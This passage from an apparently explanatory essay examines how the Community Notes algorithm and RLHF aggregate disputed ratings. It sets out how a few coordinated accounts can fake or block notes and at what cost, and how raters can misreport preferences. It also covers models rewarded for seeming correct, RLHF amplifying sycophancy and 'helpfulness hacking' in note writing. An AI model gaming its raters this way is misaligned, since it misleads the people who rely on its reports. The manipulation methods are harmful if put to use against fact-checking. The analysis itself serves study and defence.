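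The IPCC's current dispute shows how blocking produces delay. Its members must agree on when to publish the next three reports. Some governments want all three out in time for the global stocktake, a UN review of climate progress that ends in late 2028. Others want at least one to come later, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that the October meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timeline. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review timeline* (Varadhan, 2026) reported that the impasse had lasted nearly three years.

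On 4 December the governments agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed talks on the timeline to a meeting in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that finishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026. The governments that prefer a later date may therefore get one without persuading the others.

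People who use a veto may also have good reasons. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, describes the argument that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, and that hurrying them to meet a diplomatic deadline would politicise the science. A veto causes the same delay whether the people using it are obstructive or careful, so it is hard to design a rule that stops only the obstructive ones.

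### When errors on both sides cancel

When both parties are wrong, their errors cancel at the midpoint only if the truth lies halfway between them. If the true figure were 60, camps at 100 and 20 would give exactly the right midpoint. But the human share of warming is about 98 percent, so a camp at 20 is 78 points too low. The other camp would have to be at 176 to cancel that error, but nobody holds that view and a scale that stops at 100 would not let them express it.

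A median is less demanding because it only needs about as many people to be too high as too low, whatever the sizes of their errors. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) studied a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the median guess was within 1 percent of the truth. The low guesses were more spread out than the high ones. Half of the guesses below the median were within about 45 pounds of it, while half of those above were within about 29 pounds. The median was still accurate because each guess counted once, however far off it was.

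The visitors guessing the ox's weight had all seen the same animal, had to be right to win a prize, and had not been through a years-long campaign to convince half of them that the ox was thin. Errors tend to cancel when people make them independently and are as likely to guess too high as too low. A propaganda campaign pushes many people in the same direction, and adding more raters doesn't help because they have heard the same campaign.

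Errors that favor different parties on different questions don't make midpoint answers accurate. A model that understates the human role in warming and overstates some risk that the other party plays down might look balanced in a test of political bias, but it would still get both questions wrong.

The best feature of two-sided approval is that it blocks falsehoods that only Democrats or only Republicans like, because the other party rejects them. Unfortunately, it also blocks true statements that only one party accepts, so a campaign that wants to block a true statement only has to make it unpopular in one party.

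## How coordinated raters can fake or block agreement on Community Notes

Community Notes is the best-known working example of two-sided approval. Because X publishes its code and ratings, researchers can calculate how much support a note needs from each side and how few accounts can supply or withhold it.

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot at Twitter (now X) with 500 contributors. At first, a note was valid if 84 percent of raters found it helpful. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain that they wanted something harder to manipulate than a vote count, because the data and code would be public. They settled on requiring approval from raters who usually disagree.

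The team accepts that this rule keeps some accurate notes off the site. Coleman defends it by arguing that a note readers consider biased may reduce trust in all the others.

### How the note score works

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the algorithm models every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note score + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

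The global average is a constant for the whole system, and leniency accounts for raters who like almost everything. Viewpoints are positions on a single line that runs from negative to positive. The software works out these positions from past ratings, without anyone labeling the ends left and right. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the line typically corresponds to political orientation. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the last term is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note score measures the approval that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain. To be published, a note needs a score of about 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5.

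Suppose there are two equal groups of raters, one with a viewpoint of +1 and the other of −1. Their leniency is zero and the global average is 0.17, the figure the algorithm finds in X's real data. If the first group rates a note helpful and the second rates it not helpful, the formula gives two equations:

1 = 0.17 + note score + note viewpoint

0 = 0.17 + note score − note viewpoint

Adding them brings the note's viewpoint to zero but leaves its score at 0.33, which is too low to pass. If both groups rate the note helpful, its viewpoint is also zero, but its score is 0.83, which easily passes.

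For any pair of approval rates, the note score without the full model's penalty terms is the midpoint of the two groups' rates minus the baseline of 0.17. The size of each group makes no difference, which protects against a large camp that votes together. If 900 people in one group like a note and 100 in the other don't, 90 percent of raters approve, but the score is still 0.33.

However, a midpoint lets strong support in one group make up for weak support in the other. A score of 0.40 requires a midpoint of 74 percent, so if everyone in one group likes a note, 48 percent of the other group has to like it. This accounts for the average rater's leniency, which Selvam and colleagues also put at 0.17 and which the model subtracts too. Without that subtraction, the midpoint would have to reach only 57 percent, and 14 percent of the other group would be enough.

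A note's score depends heavily on the baseline. If its approval rates matched Gallup's 2026 figures on the cause of warming, 90 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans, it would score 0.42 with the lower baseline and 0.25 with the higher one. Like any midpoint, the score can also drift.

### Penalties and safeguards

The full model penalises large estimates, which pulls every number towards zero unless enough ratings justify it. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on the note score has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings that show no helpfulness at all:

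note score = unpenalised score × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

The note that both groups like would score only 0.26 after four ratings, 0.44 after ten and 0.76 after a hundred. Whether a note passes the 0.40 threshold therefore depends partly on how many ratings it gets, and a note can fail without anyone opposing it. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that failed the core model only because their scores were below 0.40. A third of them would have passed with enough further ratings like the ones they already had, but many received few or none after the first days.

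The penalty on note scores is also five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints, so the model tends to attribute support to a shared viewpoint. Suppose only the first group rates a note, and everyone in it approves. Without penalties, the ratings would fit a good note and a merely partisan one equally well. With the penalties, the model attributes five-sixths of the support to viewpoint, and the note's score stays below 0.14 no matter how many members of that group rate it.

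*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model's penalties pull a new rater's viewpoint towards zero. The model therefore treats newcomers as neutral, and neutral raters have the most influence on note scores. After adjusting for viewpoint, the model also gives careless raters as much weight as careful ones.

X has added other safeguards. A note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint line. The system looks for accounts whose ratings match suspiciously often, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. Notes that draw many complaints, such as about unreliable sources, need a score of at least 0.50. X also briefly delays publishing a successful note to collect more ratings, and locks its status after two weeks. Since late 2025, a second scoring model has been able to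 publish notes with fewer ratings.

### When a minority marks down good notes

Nobody knows which notes on X deserved to appear, so researchers can't directly count the algorithm's mistakes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated the notes and raters instead. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint, and each of 10,750 raters a leniency and a viewpoint. They then generated about 1.8 million ratings, spread across notes and raters roughly as they are on X, and ran X's open-source code on them. They counted a note as deserving publication if its true helpfulness was above 0.40 and its true viewpoint was not too extreme.

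In a smaller test in which every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3 percent of the deserving notes. With realistic gaps in the ratings, it generally missed more than 40 percent, even though every rater was honest. It missed more than 80 percent when raters differed greatly in leniency.

Honest polarization had mixed effects. When the raters were polarized but the notes were not, a smaller share of published notes were undeserving. When the notes were strongly polarized, almost 80 percent of published notes were undeserving, presumably often because they were too one-sided. Both kinds of error became more common when people mainly rated notes from their own side.

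Without polarization or dishonest raters, the published notes were on average only about 1 percent less helpful than the notes that should have been published, so many of these errors must have involved borderline cases, where a mistake matters less.

Truong and colleagues then added "bad raters", who rated honestly unless a note was good enough to publish, in which case they reversed their rating. When about 12 percent of raters did this every time, the system published only undeserving notes. These raters acted independently, so there was no coordination for X to detect.

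The algorithm filters out people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. Truong and colleagues blame the collapse on this filter, because once bad raters exceed about 12 percent, they change the outcomes and start to look reliable. But the results were much the same in their supplementary tests with the filter off, so it probably gave little protection to begin with.

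Coordinated bad raters could also target one viewpoint by marking down only its notes. Suppression of those notes began to rise when bad raters made up about 5 percent of all raters and was complete at about 20 percent. The share of targeted notes published fell from around 20 percent to 1 percent, while notes on the other side were largely unaffected. Polarization and selective rating among the honest majority made this easier. Depending on the levels of each, bad raters had to make up 5 to 19 percent of the population to block nine-tenths of the deserving notes they targeted. A party's supporters could therefore keep corrections off their own politicians' posts while corrections of their opponents continued to appear.

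The simulation covered only the core score and the filter for unreliable raters. It left out the requirement for minimum support from each side, the search for matching accounts and X's other safeguards, so 12 percent is not an estimate of the share of raters needed to break the real system. Twelve percent would also be a huge number of people, about 138,000 of the roughly 1.15 million raters in X's data from June 2025.

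Few covert operations could run that many accounts. But people who sincerely believe a false claim will also mark down accurate notes about it, and a successful campaign of manufactured doubt could easily persuade more than 12 percent of raters. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated bad raters opposed good notes on every subject, whereas a doubt campaign would affect ratings on only one.

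### Faking agreement between opponents

Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford and X's Community Notes team, studied how a group could get a poor note published. The core algorithm has no data on anyone's politics and relies entirely on how accounts have rated notes in the past. One organiser can control several accounts with different rating histories and have them all support the same note, which the algorithm will treat as agreement between opposed camps. Fossil-fuel companies gained a similar advantage from front groups.

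The team took notes less than two weeks old from X's data and calculated how many added ratings would lift each one over the 0.40 threshold. Up to 10.7 percent of notes scoring below the median of 0.24 needed fewer than ten, assuming the fake accounts can take up any viewpoint found among real raters. The figure falls to 7.0 percent if the accounts are limited to the narrower range the team achieved in its simulations. Notes that started closer to the threshold were easier to lift, and about three in ten of all notes below 0.40 needed fewer than ten ratings. No note that raters had clearly rejected, with a score below −0.05, could be lifted with fewer than ten.

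Selvam and colleagues also proved that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Laprevotte describes the reverse, where a supportive rating lowers the score. Both happen because a new rating changes the model's estimate of the note's viewpoint as well as its score.

Lifting one note was estimated to cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers, because X requires each contributor to verify one. X could raise the cost by demanding stronger proof of identity, which would exclude some genuine contributors, or more ratings per note, which would delay good notes.

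X chose a defence based on random sampling. Most people choose which notes to rate, so a group can gather on one target. X now also asks randomly chosen contributors to rate notes, and recalculates each score using only the ratings it requested. If the two scores differ by too much, the note doesn't appear. An organiser can't decide which accounts X will ask. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asks one contributor in a hundred, faking agreement would take a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost to around $3,000 a note.

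This is a sensible defence against fake accounts, but the hundredfold figure comes from a cost model, not observed attacks. The sample can also be too small to grade most notes. When Laprevotte compared two ways of choosing extra notes, only 5.5 percent of the notes selected by just the first method had enough sampled ratings to be graded, and 28.8 percent of those selected by just the second. Sampling does not help against a campaign that has misled the public.

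Four of the study's seven authors work for xAI on Community Notes, so they know the system unusually well but also have an interest in presenting its defences favourably. The study's figures cover only the core model. They exclude the search for matching accounts, the check on very active raters and the extra ratings a note attracts once it is public, all of which would make an attack harder, especially one that reused the same accounts. The rule requiring support from both sides would add little protection, because the fake accounts already appear to come from both.

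### Blocking is easier than faking

Selvam and colleagues found that a few hostile ratings could also push many published notes back below the threshold. Laprevotte compared the two kinds of attack using 10,000 notes awaiting publication and 10,000 that the core model had published. The simulated attackers used established accounts and added one rating each.

| Coordinated accounts | Waiting notes they could get published | Published notes they could remove |
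|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

Many published notes have only slightly more support than they need. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core model, the median score among notes that X had published was 0.416, just above the threshold. X lets published notes fall somewhat below the threshold before they disappear, but in some cases only to 0.39. The table leaves out X's other scoring models and its checks for coordination, and the reconstruction only approximates the core model, so the gap between the columns is more reliable than any single figure. The sampling that Selvam and colleagues describe stops a suspicious note from appearing but doesn't restore one that hostile raters have removed.

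It is difficult to make blocking harder without also making faking easier. Laprevotte proposes publishing additional notes when the evidence for them is stronger than for at least five notes X has already published. The rule would reduce the share of notes that one established account could remove from 24.4 percent to 5.6 percent. But it would also increase the share of waiting notes that five accounts could get published from 4.0 percent to 17.7 percent.

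### The 2024 UK election

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked together to protect 84 tweets from Conservative-linked accounts, including that of Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister at the time. They marked down 97 percent of the corrective notes on these tweets. They also regularly submitted notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost only during the election. Indicator could not establish who was behind the five accounts.

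Five hostile accounts can make up a much larger share of the people who rate a particular note than of all X's raters. The median note that X published between November 2025 and August 2026 had 57 ratings, so five accounts would be about 9 percent of its raters.

An unusually high share of the corrective notes on the 84 tweets lost their helpful status. This fits the simulations, but it doesn't prove that the five accounts caused the losses, because ordinary Labour and Conservative voters were also rating those notes during an election. The group also failed to remove some notes, and some of its objections were correct.

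Other groups have organised in the open. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note correcting a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. X had rated the note helpful about three hours after someone proposed it, and the note lost that status about a day after the appeal. Researchers found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and one other. Many of the subscribers who responded may have sincerely thought the notes were wrong, even though their votes were coordinated.

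### Notes that disappear after publication

Published notes often disappear even when nobody has found an organised campaign. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 30.2 percent of those later lost their helpful status. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about politics or health, or if the person who posted it was verified or had many followers. A prime minister's election tweets would therefore probably have lost more notes than average even without the five accounts.

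Publication itself seems to set off the dispute. The number of ratings rose 39 percent as soon as a note appeared, and 90 percent for notes that later disappeared. Chuai and colleagues used rating histories to compare raters with each note's author. After publication, raters who usually agreed with the author became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed became more hostile. The split was widest for the notes that disappeared.

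Only about 8 percent of the ratings in the four hours before and after publication came from people who usually disagreed with the author. Ratings overall became more favourable after publication, even for the notes that disappeared, so a simple majority vote would probably have kept many of them. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the later ratings from the author's usual opponents, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

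They interpret this as a sign that notes disappear more because of polarized or strategic rating than because of poor quality. The rerun is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing a note's harshest critics will raise its score whether or not those critics are right. Earlier research supports their interpretation, since it found that published notes are usually accurate, but some of the notes that disappeared must have deserved to disappear.

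Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between individual bias, partisan disagreement and organised manipulation. X can suspend accounts for coordinated manipulation, which its rules forbid, but it has no such remedy when people independently give accurate notes low ratings because they dislike the other party.

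## Raters who misreport and raters who have been misled in AI training

A developer who hires raters to train an AI model usually knows who they are, so fake accounts are less of a problem than on X. But a rater can still lie about which answer is better, or sincerely prefer a false one. Economists have studied dishonest voting for decades, and researchers have recently applied this work to RLHF.

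### How ratings become one reward

RLHF usually relies on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has some value to a rater, and that the rater is more likely to pick the better answer when the difference in value is larger:

chance of preferring A to B = e^(value of A) ÷ (e^(value of A) + e^(value of B))

If the two answers are equally valuable, the chance that the rater picks A is 50 percent. If A is better by 1, it is 73 percent, and if A is better by 3, it is 95 percent. The formula therefore treats consistency as a measure of how strongly a rater cares, with a rater who nearly always picks A counted as caring more than one who picks it most of the time.

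A standard reward model gives each answer a single score for all raters. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an accurate answer about warming and 40 prefer a vague one. The scores that best fit these choices differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. They would differ by the same amount if all 100 raters leaned slightly towards the accurate answer, so the scores don't show whether the raters disagreed.

The next stage of training can exaggerate the gap. In the usual formula, it multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(gap/β), where the setting β limits how far the model can move from its starting point. If β is 0.1, a model that began by giving each answer half the time would end up giving the majority's answer 98 percent of the time.

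Raters can exploit RLHF by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard RLHF implicitly combines conflicting preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for every rival it beats on each ballot. Voters can gain under this rule by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last, even if they quite like that rival.

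### What one dishonest rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, shows how a rater can gain by lying under two existing methods. One maximises the raters' total satisfaction, and the other maximises that of the worst-off rater.

The example for the first method has two raters and two answers. The answers differ in two features, which are abstract in the original but could be technical detail and plain language. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on technical detail and 0 on plain language. Rater 1 cares only about technical detail, and rater 2 cares only about plain language.

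| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Honest total** | **1.0** | **0.75** |
| Rater 1 pretends to dislike plain language | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total with the lie** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

The lie changes the winner from A to B, and rater 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can leave everyone with almost no benefit. The rater claims to love a feature that nobody cares about, because the answer this rater slightly prefers happens to have a lot of it. But the proof assumes that each honest rater has a very mild preference, which is why one person claiming the strongest preference allowed can outweigh all the others. A lone liar could not do this to hundreds of people who felt as strongly as the liar claimed to.

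### The cost of removing the incentive to lie

A developer could insist on a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that this can greatly reduce welfare, meaning the raters' average satisfaction. With k raters, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. For 100 raters that is 1 percent, and collecting more ratings from each person doesn't help.

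The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections from the 1970s. The theorem says that if a voting rule doesn't involve chance and allows at least three different winners, it can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always decides. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat each possible answer as a candidate and each rater as a voter. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must be a dictatorship or be restricted to two answers. Letting the method use chance only adds methods that pick among such rules at random.

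Letting one rater dictate the answer can greatly reduce the total value to all raters. Imagine that each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and that they all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. The second choice would give a total of 99, but whichever rater is the dictator will pick their own favourite, which gives a total of about 1.

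Welfare here measures whether raters get the answers they want. If most of them want a false answer, giving it to them maximizes welfare.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the 1/k limit by making stronger assumptions. Their method uses each rater's choices to estimate how much that person likes or dislikes each feature of an answer. It then takes the median across raters for each feature separately, as Moulin's result on medians suggests. Because the estimates are uncertain, it picks the model with the best worst-case performance across the range of plausible medians.

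If the developer knew every rater's preferences exactly, nobody would gain by lying. When the developer has to estimate those preferences, a small incentive to lie can remain, because an error might make a mild preference for something look like a dislike. The upper limit on the gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings per person, so halving it takes four times as many ratings.

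The guarantee requires that each rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, that each rater has judged a sufficiently varied set of examples, and that a model can have any amount of one feature regardless of the others. The last assumption is hard to accept for text, since an answer that explains every uncertainty can't also be very short. But the method needs it so that the developer can settle each feature separately. With an odd number of raters and exact estimates, the method then amounts to a majority vote on whether each feature should be as high or as low as possible.

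### Voting on each question, or picking a rater at random

Under the strategyproof rule that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, people vote on each question separately. This avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite problem because each vote is between only two answers. A person's total satisfaction is the sum of their satisfaction on each question, so voting for the answer they like less can't help them.

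Voting this way ignores how strongly people feel. If nine raters slightly prefer one answer and the tenth would be badly harmed by it, the nine win. A developer also needs a good idea of which questions users will ask, and a real model can write far more than two answers to each.

Another strategyproof option is random dictatorship, which draws one rater by lottery and does what that person wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer can train a single model to give each person the same, or nearly the same, expected satisfaction as the lottery. Random dictatorship gives people fair chances but rules out compromises that are nobody's first choice. In the worst case, it achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare.

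A campaign of manufactured doubt affects these rules differently. If 60 percent of raters prefer the accurate answer about warming, a majority vote always selects it, while a random dictatorship selects it 60 percent of the time. If the campaign reduces that support to 48 percent, the majority vote now always selects the vague answer, but the random dictatorship still selects the accurate one 48 percent of the time.

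Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof in their model if raters always pick the answer they prefer, but not if their choices are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. A rater with a mild preference for A would honestly pick it perhaps 60 percent of the time. By picking it every time, the rater appears to have a strong preference and gets more influence. This is why the result is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues' finding that raters can manipulate existing methods.

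### Why honest raters can still pass on a false belief

Under a strategyproof rule, raters gain nothing by lying. But a rater who believes a campaign's message will honestly choose the wrong answer, and the rule will count that choice, as it is designed to do.

Suppose a number describes how each of five raters feels about answers that firmly say humans caused the warming. The number is positive if the rater likes such answers and negative if the rater prefers hedging. The developer trains the model to be firm if the combined number is positive and to hedge if it is negative.

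| Situation | Reported attitudes | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The last rater exaggerates | 3, 2, 1, −1, −10 | −1.0 | 1 |
| A campaign persuades the middle rater | 3, 2, −1, −1, −2 | 0.2 | −1 |

The liar would have succeeded under an average but fails under the median. However, persuading one person is enough to make the median negative, even though everyone still reports honestly. The average would have stayed positive, so the median, which protects better against lying, protects less well against persuasion in this example.

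Some people also want a model to give an answer they know is false. A tobacco lobbyist might know that smoking causes cancer and still want the model to call the question unsettled. Under a strategyproof rule, the lobbyist can report this preference truthfully, because honesty in these theorems means accurately reporting what you want the model to do.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) show why a developer can't always detect misled raters by studying their votes. They assume that a rater judges an answer by its true quality plus a personal bias towards some attribute, such as length. If enough raters have judged the same comparisons, the developer can work out from the votes how biased they are relative to one another, but not how biased they are overall.

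For example, the votes would be the same whether all the raters overvalued vague answers by 1 or vague answers were really better by 1. If a campaign has persuaded only one party, the votes can show that the parties differ, but the developer still needs outside evidence to know which is right.

Experiments have shown that honest raters can reward the wrong thing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an earlier case in which people watched videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, so they gave positive feedback. The paper suggests modelling what raters believe and interpreting their feedback accordingly, but notes that nobody can do this precisely in practice.

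Changing raters' beliefs can also change their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of a car taking a direct route along the edge of a cliff, which is a good choice for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a poor driver. In a human study, priming people with different beliefs about an AI agent's abilities led to a statistically significant change in which behaviour they preferred. This shows that someone can influence ratings without asking anyone to lie, although the study wasn't about political propaganda.

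### Raters without a settled opinion

The theorems assume that raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that each person gave to very similar material in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

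One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had scored the same exchange inconsistently. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of these cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. Because they classified only inconsistent ratings, these counts can't show how common either kind of rating is overall. Inattention may also explain some of the cases, although they report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

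If raters without an opinion chose at random, they would mostly weaken the signal. Suppose 80 percent of people with firm opinions prefer the accurate answer, and 30 percent of all raters pick at random. The accurate answer would still get 71 percent of the votes. But in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their errors didn't fully cancel out.

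A person without a settled opinion may rely on whatever comes to mind first. If they have heard for years that scientists disagree, the first thing to come to mind could easily be a vague sense that the subject is controversial. A doubt campaign might therefore change ratings without giving people any lasting belief. Neither dataset tests this directly, since Ghafouri and colleagues mainly studied ratings of harm and of chatbot replies.

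### From biased ratings to a biased model

Bias in ratings can pass through the reward model into the final model. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested this with job recommendations in *From Constitutions to Control*. A model had to recommend either a mostly female or a mostly male occupation to people with male or female names. The researchers took preferences that went against gender stereotypes and reversed a growing share of them, from none to all.

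They trained ordinary neural reward models on 400 of these comparisons, used them to select answers to new questions, and trained language models on the selected answers. The more bias they added, the more often the final models made stereotyped recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the altered comparisons were only about jobs. If doubt spreads in the same way, ratings distorted by a campaign about climate change might affect answers on other scientific subjects.

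Reward models built from a written rubric passed on much less of the bias. The rubric included an item about treating people differently because of their gender, but none that could favour the stereotyped choice directly. The test wasn't entirely even, because the rubric models were trained on only half as many of the altered job comparisons, along with unaltered data on other subjects.

The experiment is good evidence that this kind of transmission can happen, but it doesn't show how much of it happens in commercial training. AI models supplied the original preferences, and the researchers added the bias themselves and trained on selected answers instead of using full reinforcement learning.

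Ferrara and colleagues also planted a bias in 60 simulated raters, who favoured answers signed with certain kinds of names. If two answers were equally good, the raters would have picked the one with the favoured kind of name about 70 percent of the time. The researchers trained a model on the raters' comparisons using direct preference optimisation, which doesn't require a separate reward model. The model was equally likely to use either kind of name at first, but after training it had a 96 percent chance of using the favoured kind.

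Their correction removed 81 to 95 percent of this shift. On real ratings, where people preferred longer answers, it removed about half of the resulting increase in length. To use it, a developer has to name the unwanted attribute and decide how often the model should show it. That is reasonable for length or gendered names, but for doubt about a scientific finding, the developer would first have to judge whether the doubt is justified.

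Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how training amplifies a model's tendency to agree too readily with users. To a first approximation, training makes agreement more common if answers that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than those that don't. In their computational experiments, such scoring gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every setup tested. The same reasoning should apply to vague answers if raters prefer them.

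### Worst cases and real rating pools

Strategyproof rules probably lose less welfare in practice than the worst-case theorems suggest. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested random dictatorship on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and chatbot answers. In each case, it lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, because the extreme conflicts in the proof didn't arise. But the researchers estimated people's preferences from their choices using the same linear model that the theorems assume, so the test can't show how well that model describes people.

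Raters may also be less strategic than the theorems assume. A contractor paid by the hour may not care how the final model responds, and has little influence on it as one of thousands. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that raters may be strategic or ideologically motivated, but may also be inattentive or reflect how a company hires. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) discusses laboratory experiments in which people sometimes misreported their preferences even when they had nothing to gain, perhaps because they didn't understand the rule. Lying is a more serious danger when a company invites feedback from the public, since people who want to influence the model are more likely to volunteer. They can also coordinate, but the definition of a strategyproof rule in these papers covers only one person misreporting at a time.

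For disputed facts, sincere error seems to be a bigger problem than deliberate misreporting, because people can be wrong without any strategy, coordination or interest in AI. Going by Gallup's 2026 figures, a representative pool of 1,000 American raters could include more than 300 who honestly prefer a wrong answer about the cause of global warming.

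## What a language model learns when approval from both sides is the reward

Li and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), which would use the Community Notes approval test to train the model that writes the notes. As a filter, the test has to reject bad notes by people who mostly wrote them to inform readers, but as a training reward it also has to stay reliable while a model keeps adjusting its writing towards whatever scores best.

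### How RLCF would work

RLCF would learn from the ratings of the whole Community Notes population, whereas ordinary RLHF usually learns from a small group's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model would predict how several types of user would rate a draft note. Software would then combine the predicted ratings into an expected bridging score, much as X does with real ratings, and training would make the language model more likely to write notes that score highly.

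Suppose someone posts that the sun is causing global warming, and the model can write three replies. The approval rates are invented.

| Draft note | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity has caused nearly all recent warming | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| The planet has warmed by more than 1 °C since the late 1800s | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| The sun has caused half of the warming (polished, with misleading citations) | 50% | 90% | 70% |

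With two equal camps, the bridging formula ranks notes by the midpoint of the camps' approval rates. Training would therefore favour the second note, which is true but doesn't correct the post. If fewer people in camp 1 noticed the third note's misleading citations, and the camp's approval of it rose from 50 to 65 percent, that false note would rank first with a midpoint of 77.5 percent.

Li and colleagues warn that persuasive but inaccurate notes can win approval, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They expect this risk to grow because more capable models can assemble what looks like solid evidence for nearly any claim. They also expect a model that only maximises the predicted score to settle quickly on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style.

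They suggest reducing blandness by rewarding new styles and new approaches to a subject as well as high scores. That might make the notes less dull, but it probably wouldn't put the cause of warming back into the second note, because camp 2 objects to the claim however the model words it.

### What X has put into use

X has adopted AI note writers, but whether it has adopted RLCF is less clear. In September 2025 it began letting outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, which human contributors rate like any others. In February 2026 it added Collaborative Notes, in which a contributor's request for a note prompts Grok to draft one, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). Other contributors rate the draft or suggest changes, and the system determines whether a new version is a meaningful improvement. At first,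 only contributors with "top writer" status could start a Collaborative Note.

Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, told Engadget that the feature could also make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback". He seems to be describing RLCF, though a model can revise a note after a suggestion without being retrained.

A larger system, the Community Writer, comes closer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One of the system's two writing models, CN Grok, was trained further on Community Notes data to write notes "people will find helpful". Miller and colleagues don't say how the reward was calculated, so the method could be RLCF or something simpler. They still call Collaborative Notes a pilot.

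Predicted approval also guides the Community Writer at other stages. One model estimates how likely a post is to end up with an approved note, and the system skips many posts that score badly. After the writing models produce drafts, another model predicts whether raters will find each one helpful. The system also compares each draft with the 100 most recent successes and the 100 most recent failures. Once a note is open for rating, the system checks its ratings every minute and can withdraw it after as few as three ratings.

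In four weeks of June 2026, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The system kept 116,649 of them, drafted notes for 76,787, and submitted notes on 8,981. X displayed notes on 946 posts.

This much selection could teach the system to leave some false posts uncorrected. If corrections on a partisan subject rarely win approval, the model that chooses which posts to correct will probably learn to skip that subject, however false the posts are. A few hostile early ratings might also get an accurate note withdrawn before most raters see it.

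The system tests evidence as well as approval. One check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources. If a note says that an image comes from another event, the source has to contain the same image. This check covers only posts with pictures or video.

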